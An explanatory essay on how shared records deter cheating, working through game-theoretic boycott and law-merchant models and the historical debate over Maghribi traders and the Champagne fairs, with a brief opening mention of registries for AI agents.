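# Community enforcement through shared records, from medieval traders to online platforms and AI agents

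## How a shared record can punish a cheat

In community enforcement, when someone cheats one member of a group, other members punish the cheat. This can keep people honest where no court reaches them and where the two sides of a deal may never meet again. The other members learn of the cheating from a letter, a court, a credit file or a rating, and then refuse to deal with the cheat or deal only on worse terms. Eleventh-century merchants relied on community enforcement for overseas trade, and buyers and sellers in online marketplaces rely on it now. By 2026, developers had begun to build registries meant to serve a similar purpose for AI agents, which are programs that make deals on someone's behalf.

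In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) explains that people cooperate because cheating one of them brings sanctions from the others. Economists call this multilateral punishment because people who lost nothing also take part, whereas in bilateral punishment the victim acts alone. The victim knows what happened, but third parties usually need a shared record, meaning information about a party's past conduct that later partners can consult before dealing with that party.

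### The temptation in a single deal

At the Champagne fairs, the great markets of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, merchants often brought samples but too little stock to meet demand. They sold the rest by promising to deliver goods of similar quality at a later time and place (Milgrom, North and Weingast, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, 1990). A seller who shipped something worse could be far away before the buyer found out.

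Milgrom and colleagues reduce such a deal to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties chooses to be honest or to cheat without knowing what the other will choose. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, writes the payoffs as follows, with the row party's payoff first:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1+g |
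| Cheat | 1+g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Payoffs are measured in units of the profit each trader makes from an honest deal. If only one trader cheats, he earns 1+g and his victim loses ℓ. Both g and ℓ are positive, and g is less than 1+ℓ, so the two earn less in total than if both had been honest.

Cheating earns 1+g instead of 1 if the partner is honest, and 0 instead of −ℓ if the partner cheats. So each party cheats whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0 when they could have had 1 by being honest. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium of a single deal, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

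Repeated dealing can change this if a trader's conduct today affects their later earnings. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a trader values profit from the next deal relative to the same profit now. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 in the next deal is worth 0.9 now, and a profit of 1 in the deal after that is worth 0.81. A trader may have a high δ because they are patient or because their next deal is only a few days away.

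Patience is no help if the next partner knows nothing. Milgrom and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, an infinity of traders who pair off in such a way that no two ever meet twice and no trader's conduct can influence his later partners even indirectly. Everyone then cheats at every opportunity, however high δ is. (In a smaller community, distrust can spread from victim to victim until it comes back to the first cheat; theorists call this contagion, and it works without any record.)

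### The condition for honesty under a boycott

Suppose that everyone in the community learns of every cheat, and that nobody ever again deals with a person who has cheated. An honest trader earns 1 now and 1 in every later deal, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1−δ). A cheat earns 1+g once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is at least as good when

1/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1+g).

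The same result follows from a more general inequality in Wolitzky's survey, which requires the one-off gain from cheating to be at most δ/(1−δ) times what the cheat loses in each later period. δ must be at least 0.5 if cheating doubles the profit on a deal (g = 1), and at least 0.8 if it multiplies the profit by five (g = 4).

Whether cheating can be deterred does not depend on the victim's loss, ℓ. A swindle that ruins the buyer is no harder to deter than one that annoys him, so long as the swindler gains the same from both. The size of the community doesn't matter either, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone learns everything, which Wolitzky calls strong for small groups and extreme for large ones.

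A boycott by the whole community can deter cheating when a boycott by the victim alone would not. For example, suppose a trader with δ = 0.9 and g = 1 deals with his partners in strict rotation. If only the victim boycotts him, he loses one deal in every round, so the relevant discount factor is the one between two meetings with the same partner. With six partners that is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, which is just enough to keep him honest, but with seven it falls to 0.48 and he cheats. If all his partners boycott him, the relevant δ stays at 0.9 however many he has.

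### When some partners do not look

In practice some later partners never see the record, because they may live too far away or find it too much trouble to check. Let p be the share who do see it, and assume that the rest treat a stranger as honest.

It is tempting to suppose that a cheat goes back to honest trade with the partners who have not looked. He has no reason to. His record cannot get any worse, so he cheats them as well and earns 1+g from each. A later deal is therefore worth (1−p)(1+g) to him on average, and honesty is at least as good when

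1/(1−δ) ≥ (1+g) + (1−p)(1+g)δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ turns this into (1+g)(1−δp) ≤ 1, or

δp ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, p must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so more than half of a trader's later partners must see what he did. With g = 4, p must be at least 0.89. If g exceeds 9, the record cannot deter cheating at this δ even if everybody reads it.

Even the most patient trader profits from cheating if too few partners see the record. Because δ is always below 1, the share of partners who see it, p, must exceed g/(1+g) to deter anyone. When g = 1, for example, cheating is profitable for every trader if only half of the partners see the record.

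Biologists who study indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a good reputation, reached the same bound in a different way. In their usual model, a donor gives up c so that someone else gains b. If two people each decide whether to help the other, and payoffs are again measured in units of the profit from mutual help, then g and ℓ both equal c/(b−c), and g/(1+g) equals c/b. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) cites an earlier finding that cooperation evolves if b/c > 1/q, where q is the probability that a donor remembers the recipient's reputation. This is the coverage condition as δ approaches 1, with q in place of p.

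Ohtsuki and colleagues themselves study a different gap, deeds that nobody observes, and they find that it does less damage. A bad reputation, once acquired, follows its owner into all his dealings until someone sees him do better. The boycott model gives the same ranking. Suppose that every partner reads the record but that a cheat enters it only with probability q. Someone who cheats until the community catches him can expect (1+g)/(1−δ(1−q)), and honesty does at least as well when δq/(1−δ) ≥ g. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, q need only be 0.11. Catching one cheat in nine is enough if all later partners look, whereas more than half of them must look even if no cheat goes unrecorded. (This does assume that the mark is permanent and that honest traders never receive one by mistake.)

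Even a single bit that only one person sees can deter cheating between people who will never meet again. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), everybody deals twice, first as a junior with a senior and then as a senior with a new junior. A junior who cheats an honest senior gets a mark, which only the next partner can read. Some people are honest by disposition towards anyone without a mark, and the rest calculate. If cheating an honest partner has a payoff of 1.5 and honesty has a payoff of 1, all the calculating juniors deal honestly with an unmarked senior when at least half of the population is honest by disposition, and none of them do when the honest share is a third or less. The mark needs many honest people to be effective in this model because calculating seniors, who have no future to protect, always cheat.

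### Why an uninjured party would punish

In a boycott, people turn away business because of a wrong done to someone else. They do this partly to protect themselves. Everyone expects a marked trader to cheat again, since he has nothing left to lose, and anyone who deals honestly with him will lose ℓ. In Li and Lukyanov's model, people have a further reason to be cautious, because only calculating people ever acquire the mark, so it shows that the trader is one of them.

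Traders have less reason to boycott a cheat for their own protection when he can offer a deal that looks safe and profitable. Milgrom and colleagues recognise that traders will be reluctant to join a boycott in that case, so their adjusted tit-for-tat makes it an offence not to punish an offender. In ordinary tit-for-tat, a trader copies what his partner did in their last deal, whereas in the adjusted version he responds to how his partner treated somebody else. He starts out honest. After that, he cheats his partner if he followed the rule in his own last deal and the partner broke it in the partner's last deal. Otherwise he is honest.

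Suppose that A cheats B and next meets C, who has done nothing wrong. The rule requires C to cheat A, and requires A to deal honestly and accept a loss of ℓ, after which A is back in good standing. If C deals honestly with A instead, C has broken the rule, and the next trader C meets will cheat him. That trader punishes C because he would otherwise be cheated in turn, and the same threat applies to each later trader who is due to punish someone.

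The rule is an equilibrium if it survives two temptations. A trader in good standing who cheats gains g now and, in his next deal, gets −ℓ where he would have had 1. He stays honest if δ(1+ℓ) ≥ g. An offender facing his punishment could cheat back and get 0 instead of −ℓ, but then he has offended again and will take the loss of ℓ in the following deal, where he would otherwise have earned 1. He submits if δ(1+ℓ) ≥ ℓ. Together these give the condition in Milgrom and colleagues' theorem:

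δ ≥ max[ℓ/(1+ℓ), g/(1+ℓ)].

C's temptation to be merciful adds nothing to it, because C would give up g now and suffer for it later.

With g = ℓ = 1, the rule works if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for the permanent boycott, although the punishment lasts for only one deal. But under this rule the threshold depends on the victim's loss. If ℓ = 4, δ must be at least 0.8, because an offender has to be willing to accept a loss of 4 to regain his good name.

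Punishing is easy in the prisoner's dilemma because C punishes A by cheating him, and profits from it. Milgrom and colleagues accept that this is special to the game. They expect the other motive, C's fear of being punished next, to hold more generally, including in boycotts where the punisher gives up a profit. But that motive requires a lot of information. C has to know that A broke the rule, and C's next partner has to know that C cheated A as a punishment and not out of greed.

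### The jobs that any such system must get done

Long-distance merchants could not see for themselves whether two other merchants had kept their bargain. Somebody had to find out and pass it on, and each step takes effort that mostly benefits other people. Milgrom and colleagues built their model of the law merchant, the private commercial judges of medieval Europe, around this problem. Six jobs recur wherever people have tried to run a shared record, and later sections show how each period did them.

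1. Identify the parties. A record attaches to a name. On a platform that lets anyone quit and rejoin under a new one, Wolitzky notes, no punishment can push an established trader below what a newcomer earns.

2. Report the cheating. The victim has already lost his money, and documenting the episode costs him more. He may also fear that the other side will answer a bad report with one of its own.

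3. Check the report. An accuser may be lying, and the accused may tamper with the evidence. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets people erase any signal about their latest act before it enters their record, and proves that those who stay in the market long enough almost always cheat, however patient they are. By erasing, a person can always keep the record he has, so misconduct never costs him anything later on. Only the hope of a better record can make him cooperate, and that hope is gone once his record is as good as it can be.

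4. Consult the record. Looking costs time or money, and where nearly everyone is honest it seldom turns anything up. A trader who looks anyway helps to deter cheating against everybody else, and in Milgrom and colleagues' model nobody but his current partner would ever know if he stopped. The coverage condition puts a number on how many can stop before honesty fails.

5. Punish. Those who read a bad record have to act on it, even when the offender's business is attractive.

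6. Readmit. Adjusted tit-for-tat takes an offender back after one costly deal, and the Champagne fairs treated a convicted cheat who had paid the judgment against him as a merchant in good standing. Readmission can also help with reporting: Wolitzky describes models in which temporary ostracism draws truthful reports out of traders and permanent ostracism does not. It has to cost the offender something, though. When Li and Lukyanov let every mark disappear before the next deal, all the calculating players cheat.

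## Maghribi traders in the eleventh century

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who wanted to sell goods in Sicily could travel with them or send them to an agent in Palermo. An agent spared him the cost and danger of the voyage. The agent unloaded the goods, paid the customs and the bribes, found storage, and decided when, to whom and at what price to sell. But the merchant could not watch the sale, so the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

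The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribi traders kept such agents honest through a boycott. He called the arrangement a coalition. Its members hired only one another as agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any other member. If a known cheat later sent out goods of his own, members could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

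The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim West (Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt) who did business from Spain to Constantinople. Almost everything historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat. Jews put discarded writings there because they might contain the name of God, and this congregation also stored business letters, accounts and court records, most of them in Arabic written with Hebrew characters. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about these traders. Nobody filled the storeroom systematically, so the absence of a document proves little.

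### The wage that keeps an agent honest

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) explains the boycott with a simple game-theoretic model. *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord, 2006) restates the model, and Harbord's version is even simpler if we assume that an agent without work earns nothing.

There are more agents than merchants, so an agent who loses his post may have to wait for another. In each period, a merchant offers his agent a wage, W. The agent can earn it honestly or cheat and get α instead. Even an honest agent loses his post with probability τ, because merchants sometimes have to part with an agent for reasons unrelated to his conduct. He then finds a new post with probability h in each period, while an agent who has cheated never finds one.

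Let V be what a post is worth to an honest agent over his whole career. He earns W now. In the next period he still has the post with probability 1−τ. Otherwise he is looking for another, and his search is worth H times V, where H = h/(1−δ(1−h)) allows for the wait. (The discount factor, δ, has the same meaning as before.) So

V = W + δ(1−τ)V + δτHV.

A cheat gets α once and nothing afterwards. The merchant must therefore pay enough to make V at least as large as α, and the lowest wage that does so is

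W* = α[1 − δ(1−τ) − δτH].

Suppose that an agent can steal 100 dinars, δ is 0.9 and τ is 0.1. If an honest agent who loses his post finds a new one half the time, W* is 10.8 dinars. An agent who has already cheated will never find another post if he loses this one, so H is 0 for him and it takes a wage of at least 19 dinars to keep him honest.

Merchants boycott a cheat because of this gap. Even a merchant who has lost nothing to the cheat prefers an agent with a clean record, because he saves 8.2 dinars in every period. He doesn't have to care about the victim or fear punishment for being lenient, as traders fear it under adjusted tit-for-tat. But the gap depends on τ. If nobody ever lost a post by accident, both kinds of agent would need 10 dinars and merchants would have no reason to prefer either.

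The required wage also depends on how easily cheats find work. The last two rows of this table drop the assumption that merchants never rehire them:

| Honest agent's chance of a new post | Cheat's chance of a new post | Lowest wage that keeps an agent honest (dinars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59.5 |

(When cheats can find work, the wage is W* divided by 1−δH′, where H′ is H with the cheat's chance in place of h.)

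In the last row, merchants ignore the record. A cheat can then expect another merchant to hire him soon, giving him more goods to steal, so merchants have to pay an agent about five and a half times as much to keep him honest as they would if nobody rehired cheats. If an agent adds 30 dinars to a merchant's profit, no merchant in that row can afford to hire one, and the trade disappears.

### Why the victim would dismiss the cheat

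The wage gap explains why other merchants avoid a known cheat, but Harbord points out that it does not explain why the victim would dismiss him. Suppose only the victim knows about the theft. All agents in the model are alike, so the victim has learned nothing about this one's character, and the agent will work honestly in the next period for the usual wage. If finding a replacement costs anything, the victim keeps him. Agents foresee this, so they cheat every time.

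The boycott works in Greif's model only if merchants can replace agents at no cost, or if every merchant sees what every agent does. Harbord doubts that either condition held. Greif himself described replacement as costly, and although merchants could monitor their own agents quite accurately, they did not see what other merchants' agents did.

In Harbord's solution, the victim keeps the agent but makes him pay compensation, and the other merchants boycott the agent only if he refuses. The payment must at least cancel the agent's gain from cheating, which is 89.2 dinars in the example (the 100 he took less the wage he gave up). It must also be small enough that he would rather pay than never work again.

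Compensation has an advantage over a permanent boycott where merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft. Under a boycott, more honest agents lose their reputations over time until too few are left and trade collapses, whereas an agent who has paid compensation keeps working. But a merchant who can expect compensation has a reason to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that the Maghribis discouraged this by letting anyone cheat a merchant who had himself been accused of cheating.

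### What happened to the accused

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) count five incidents in Greif's work that could be direct evidence of a boycott and dispute every one.

Greif's leading example is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. In 1055 Abun complained to Hayyim ben Ammar in Alexandria that, whatever the subject, somebody would say he had taken a Maghribi gentleman's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun and resumed only after he compensated the man he had wronged.

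The letter, which Edwards and Ogilvie print in translation, mentions neither a boycott in Sicily nor any compensation. Sicily appears only in Hayyim's family nickname. The one person who had stopped answering Abun was Naharay ben Nissim, a leading trader in Fustat, and within four years the two were doing business again. Abun also complained of something a person had heard in "the court of the Head", which Edwards and Ogilvie take to mean that his accusers had taken legal action.

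In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that the original uses *majlis*, which can mean any hall where people gather, rather than the Hebrew term for a court of law. He also cited another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody in those lands would join him in trading ventures. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, thinks a trader known to be dishonest may have lost all his ties. In her account, Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping associates or gaining new ones. So people whom Abun had not wronged probably did shun him. The evidence that they did so as far away as Sicily, or until he paid, is much weaker. This also matters for Harbord, who took the practice of compensation from Greif's account.

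Yahya ben Musa, who lived in al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, lost money as well as his reputation. A trader in Fustat claimed that Yahya's late father had owed him money. In 1040 Yahya wrote that when a power of attorney against him arrived from Egypt, people became hostile, and everyone who owed his father anything conspired to keep it from him. This resembles Greif's rule that members may cheat someone who has cheated, although debtors already have a reason not to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that a legal document set off the trouble and that a judge soon ended it. But the claimant also threatened Yahya with publicity, telling the rabbinical court in Fustat that he had hoped not to have to expose him "to the communities of Israel in east and west".

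Samhun ben Da'ud, of Qayrawan in Tunisia, suffered only disgrace. His associate in Fustat thought Samhun had kept too much of a joint profit, so he did not pay two of Samhun's creditors as Samhun had asked. The creditors then wrote to everyone in Qayrawan, abusing Samhun. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the letters hurt him, but they find no sign that the news went beyond the two towns or that anyone in either town stopped trading with him.

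Greif uses a letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a trader in Palermo, to show that traders feared for their reputation, though nobody punished Khalluf. Khalluf had sold his own pepper for more than his partner's, and he shared the gain even though he wanted to end the partnership. Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he hoped for an easy parting, but the partnership went on for several years until he sued. Khalluf also wrote in the letter that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said, which means he had heard bad reports of his partner and gone ahead anyway.

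Maymun ben Khalpha, also in Palermo, wrote to Naharay that his quarrel with a trader "worries all of us". Greif thinks Maymun was afraid of having to join a boycott against a man he believed to be honest. Edwards and Ogilvie have a simpler explanation. The man was the merchants' local representative, who handled storage and payments for all of them, so any doubt about his honesty was bound to worry them.

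### Courts and outsiders

In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie went further and argued that the Maghribis enforced their contracts mainly through the courts. Jewish courts appointed representatives to collect debts from distant associates, and Muslim courts drew up deeds for debts between Jews. Gil concluded that nearly every partnership began with a deed that a court had drawn up.

The Maghribis also dealt with outsiders, whom a boycott among Maghribis could not have kept honest. The merchant Joseph ibn Awkal employed many Muslim agents as well as Jewish ones, and other Maghribis formed partnerships with Muslims although Talmudic law forbade it. Greif regards these as exceptions. Of the 97 traders mentioned in Naharay's letters, only two were Muslims.

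Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, responded to the argument about courts by counting court documents. He found 29 among the 745 documents in one of Gil's collections. Three recorded disputes between merchants and agents, or six if he included doubtful cases. Thirteen concerned the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a court. He estimated that about three-quarters of the dealings between merchants and agents had no legal contract.

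Greif also cites Goldberg, who coded a random 15 percent sample of about 900 documents. Discussion of legal action, including threats of it, made up just over 1 percent of the text, and she concluded that traders seldom sought redress through formal legal channels. She also found, less favorably for Greif's account, that traders wrote even less about misconduct by agents than about legal action, and much more about the risk of choosing a bad agent. According to Greif, she thinks reputation mattered mainly in setting wages. Reputation works that way in his model too, although agents there differ only in their records.

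Edwards and Ogilvie later objected that the surviving documents are too biased a sample to measure how important the courts were. The counts are also hard to interpret, because few traders would have provoked a lawsuit or boycott they feared. The three to six court cases and five contested boycotts are therefore compatible with fear of the courts, of boycotts, or of both.

### Common ground

The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both accept that courts and reputation each played a part. Greif accepts that the traders used courts to register agreements and settle debts and accounts. He adds that courts helped the boycott by making misconduct public and defining what counted as misconduct. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped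 to enforce contracts, but they deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership.

Historians still disagree about how far bad news travelled. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that a coalition needs quick and accurate news, and that the Maghribis had neither. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also disputed what others said about them. After a merchant sent his agent an angry letter, the agent protested that he would not have thought the merchant capable of believing such people.

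Edwards and Ogilvie ask for news that reached every Maghribi and a boycott that all of them joined, which is a stricter test than deterrence requires. Under the boycott condition, deterrence depends on the share of a trader's own later partners who know what he did. Gossip in Jerusalem, Alexandria and Fustat might reach most of the people a man like Abun hoped to trade with, even if nobody in Palermo heard it. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that American businessmen of the mid-twentieth century would also pass a looser test, since they gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs. That is a good argument against treating the Maghribis as unique, but it does not show that gossip failed to keep agents honest. Uniqueness matters for Greif's wider claim that the Maghribis' collectivist culture led them to rely on the group while the more individualist Genoese relied on courts.

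### A laboratory test

A merchant who received a poor return often could not tell whether his agent had robbed him. *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017) reports that the voyage from Egypt to Sicily could take 13 to 50 days, that the sea often damaged goods, and that captains often pilfered them. Hajikhameneh and Rubin designed an experiment to test how well a shared record works when honest agents can look like cheats.

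The experiment had 576 participants in 24 sessions. In each session, 12 investors and 12 agents played for 12 rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. An investor could keep 10 tokens or entrust them to the agent, who then had 40 to share equally or keep. If he shared, an accident sometimes destroyed the investor's 20. An investor who got nothing could not tell why, but she could report the agent, which gave him a bad mark visible to every later investor in the session. Reporting was free in half of the sessions and cost 5 tokens in the others. Every session had such a record, so the experiment does not measure how much trade there would have been without one.

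| Chance of an accident | Investors who traded: free report | Investors who traded: report costs 5 | Agents who shared: free report | Agents who shared: report costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| 5% | 66% | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| 10% | 47% | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 30% | 41% | 44% | 59% | 56% |

Investors used the record. Across all sessions, they traded in 81 percent of meetings with an unmarked agent (1,555 of 1,908) and 28 percent of meetings with a marked one (426 of 1,548). Because they could not set wages, they must have avoided marked agents for fear of losing their money, rather than to save on wages as in Greif's model.

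The fee had a clear effect only where there were no accidents. It reduced both trade and sharing there, presumably because agents had less to fear when investors had to pay to report them.

Accidents generally reduced trade and sharing. But where reporting cost 5 tokens, a 5 percent chance of an accident did not reduce total earnings. The average person earned 16.5 tokens a round, compared with 16.3 without accidents, a difference well within chance. Hajikhameneh and Rubin's explanation is that investors gave marked agents the benefit of the doubt, since they might have been unlucky. Investors traded with marked agents about 15 percentage points more often than in sessions without accidents, though these agents shared less often than marked agents in those sessions. The extra trade raised agents' earnings from 18.8 to 20.5 tokens a round, while investors' earnings fell from 13.7 to 12.5.

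## Judges and records at medieval fairs

The Maghribi traders learned about one another from letters and gossip. This was harder at a large international fair, where a merchant might deal with a stranger from a town he had never visited. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a judge could solve the problem by keeping a record of people who had cheated and not paid damages.

### The fairs of Champagne

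The counts of Champagne, a county east of Paris, ruled it almost independently until the French crown annexed it in 1285. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) describes a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns. Each fair lasted about six weeks, so the market was open for most of the year. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool there, and Italians and Provençals sold spices and luxuries. For much of the thirteenth century, it was Europe's most important market for international trade.

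Merchants took orders from samples and sold much of the cloth on short-term credit. A court in Champagne could seize the property of a merchant who was still at the fair, but not of one who had gone home to Siena without paying. Milgrom and colleagues ask why a merchant who had left would obey a judgment against him. If he obeyed because other merchants would otherwise shun him, it is not obvious why they also needed a court.

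### The law merchant game

Milgrom and colleagues start from the case in the first section where no two traders ever meet twice and everyone cheats. They then add a judge, whom they call the law merchant. (Confusingly, the same name is also used for a body of commercial law that medieval merchants supposedly shared.) Each deal now has six steps:

1. Each trader may query the judge about the other, at a cost of Q. The judge says whether the other trader has any unpaid judgments. Both traders know who has queried.
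2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. Either trader may appeal to the judge, at a cost of C, but only if he queried in step 1.
4. If the plaintiff was honest and the defendant cheated, the judge awards the plaintiff damages of J. Otherwise he awards nothing. He never makes a mistake.
5. The defendant pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if he lives far away or his wealth is in land.
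6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment in a permanent record.

Milgrom and colleagues propose a strategy for every trader. A trader with no unpaid judgments always queries. He deals honestly if his partner has also queried and both records are clean. He appeals if his partner cheats him, and he pays if he loses a case. If either trader has failed to query or has an unpaid judgment, both cheat, which in practice means they don't trade.

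A cheat who pays is therefore back in good standing at once. The boycott applies only to those who refuse to pay, as in Harbord's account of the Maghribis.

### How much a judgment must cost

The strategy is an equilibrium if and only if

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[g, f(C)].

The left-hand side is the value of a clean record. An honest trader earns 1 in each later deal and spends Q on the query, so his later deals are together worth (1−Q)δ/(1−δ) today. A trader who refuses to pay a judgment earns nothing from then on, so a trader will pay only if f(J) is no greater than the profits he would lose by refusing.

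The judgment must also be large enough to deter cheating. Someone who cheats and then pays the judgment gains g and loses f(J), so f(J) must be at least g.

Finally, the victim must find it worthwhile to complain. He appeals only if the award, J, is at least the cost of the appeal, C, or equivalently if f(J) is at least f(C). Otherwise, victims stay silent and nothing enters the record. As in the simple boycott, the victim's original loss, ℓ, makes no difference.

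In the most demanding of Milgrom and colleagues' three numerical examples, the query fee is one third, the appeal cost is 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. A trader earns 7 by cheating and 1 by trading honestly (the paper's α is 7, so g is 6), and δ is 0.9.

An honest trader in this example clears two thirds on each deal, so his future trade is worth 2/3 × 9, or 6. A judgment that cost a cheater more than 6 would drive him away for good, and one that cost him less would leave him with a profit from cheating. The only judgment that works costs him exactly 6, which is also what he has to give up for the victim to receive 3 and cover the cost of the appeal. Milgrom and colleagues list the judgment as 6, but that is the cost to the payer. The victim spends all 3 on the appeal and never recovers what he lost in the deal.

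If traders are slightly more patient, the judge can choose from a range of judgments. At δ = 0.95, future trade is worth 12.7, so any judgment that costs the payer between 6 and 12.7 will work. If appeals cost slightly more and δ stays at 0.9, the system fails. With C = 4, a cheat would have to give up 8 to make an appeal worthwhile, and he would rather leave unless δ were at least 0.92.

In equilibrium nobody cheats, so nobody appeals. The costs of appeals and transfers matter only because they determine whether the threat is credible. Traders pay only the query fee, so each earns 1−Q per deal. In the example, the fee raises the δ needed for honesty to 0.9, from 0.86 under a boycott with free information.

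### Why traders pay to look

A trader would like to save the query fee and let others check records, but the system works only if very few traders do this. With g = 6 and δ = 0.9, the coverage condition in the first section requires at least 95 percent of a trader's later partners to see his record.

The rule in step 3 removes the temptation to skip the query. A trader who has not queried cannot appeal, so his partner, who knows this, cheats him without facing a judgment. Skipping the query therefore saves the fee Q but loses the whole profit of 1 on the deal, so traders query whenever Q is less than 1. The rule also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes.

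The trader pays to learn only whether his partner has an unpaid judgment. Without a judge, he would have to find his partner's previous partners and question them. He would also have to learn whether any past cheating was a justified punishment, as adjusted tit-for-tat requires. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, regards how little information traders need as Milgrom, North, and Weingast's main result. He contrasts this with blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can keep every transaction, and thinks that in many settings a complete history is not needed to deter cheats.

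According to Milgrom and colleagues, control over entry made individual queries unnecessary at the real fairs. The authorities admitted only merchants in good standing, so a trader could assume that anyone he met inside had paid any judgment against him. If so, the gatekeepers did the checking for everyone, and no trader could save money by skipping it.

### Bribes and extortion

All of this depends on an honest judge, and a judge who controls the only record has opportunities to abuse it. He might tell an honest trader that he will report a false unpaid judgment unless the trader pays him. Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge is committed to carrying out this threat. (If he were not, the trader could simply call his bluff.)

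They show that traders can still defeat the threat if each expects that paying once will lead to further demands. In their equilibrium, a trader who has ever paid a bribe faces a demand for α−Q before every later deal. This is all he could make by querying and then cheating, so his future trade is worth nothing to him.

Now consider a trader who has never paid a bribe. If he pays one, he has no future profits to protect, so he cheats his current partner and ignores the judgment. He makes α−Q, less the bribe. If he refuses, he earns nothing in this round but returns to honest trade in the next, which is worth (1−Q)δ/(1−δ). He refuses even the smallest bribe if this is at least α−Q. Milgrom and colleagues write the condition as

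α ≤ 1 + (1−Q)(2δ−1)/(1−δ).

If the condition holds, the judge gains nothing from the threat, because the trader will not pay and the judge loses his profit on the query.

Future trade must now be worth at least g plus the profit on one more deal, 1−Q, instead of only g, because a trader who refuses the bribe has to sit out a round. None of Milgrom and colleagues' three examples meets this stricter condition at the δ they give. In the most demanding one, future honest trade is worth 6, but a trader can make 6.67, less the bribe, by paying the judge and cheating his partner, so he would pay any bribe below 0.67.

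The table shows how much more patient traders would have to be. Half of every payment is lost in all three examples.

| Query fee, Q | Appeal cost, C | Gain from cheating, g | Lowest δ with an honest judge | Lowest δ that also defeats extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The differences are modest, so extortion need not ruin the system. Milgrom and colleagues found another kind of bribery harder to prevent and left the problem unsolved. A trader who really has an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to conceal it. He could then cheat a partner who believed his record was clean, ignore the new judgment, and share α−Q with the judge.

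In the most demanding example, they would have 6.67 to share, while the two traders together pay only 0.67 in query fees. The judge also has less to fear from his customers, because an honest trader can punish extortion by taking his business elsewhere for a round, but a cheat who buys concealment has no reason to punish him. The cheat's next partner suffers, but he cannot see the entry that the judge left out.

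### The courts that the fairs had

Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Champagne fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, from village courts to a high court at Troyes, and foreign merchants could use most of them. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed wardens for the fairs. The wardens were holding a court throughout each fair by the 1220s at the latest, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

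Merchants could also take their disputes to town and church courts. A priory had jurisdiction over Provins for the first seven days of the town's autumn fair, and its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last of those days. Edwards and Ogilvie think that competition for cases gave all these courts a reason to judge foreigners fairly.

The judges' official status is a less serious objection to the model than the courts' power to coerce. Milgrom and colleagues had written that a judge "might be a local official or a private merchant", and they suggested that a local lord could appoint him. But step 5 assumes that nobody can make a defendant pay, and a court in Champagne could force anyone who was still there to pay.

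The counts' courts were already serving foreign merchants when the fairs rose to prominence. This also conflicts with the sequence of events in their paper. They suggest that states replaced private enforcement in the late Middle Ages because a court that can seize property saves traders from having to check each other's records.

The two accounts are closer, however, on debtors who had left Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie ask what kept merchants from absconding before 1260, when there is no evidence that the wardens pressed a trader's home town to enforce an ordinary commercial debt. They tentatively answer that a debtor could escape prosecution only by avoiding the fairs for ever, so he paid if future trade there was worth more than the debt. The value of that future trade is the left-hand side of the law merchant condition.

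But the two explanations require different records. In the model, every later partner has to know about the unpaid judgment and refuse to trade. In Edwards and Ogilvie's explanation, the debtor stays away because he fears the court, so only his creditor and the court need to know what he owes.

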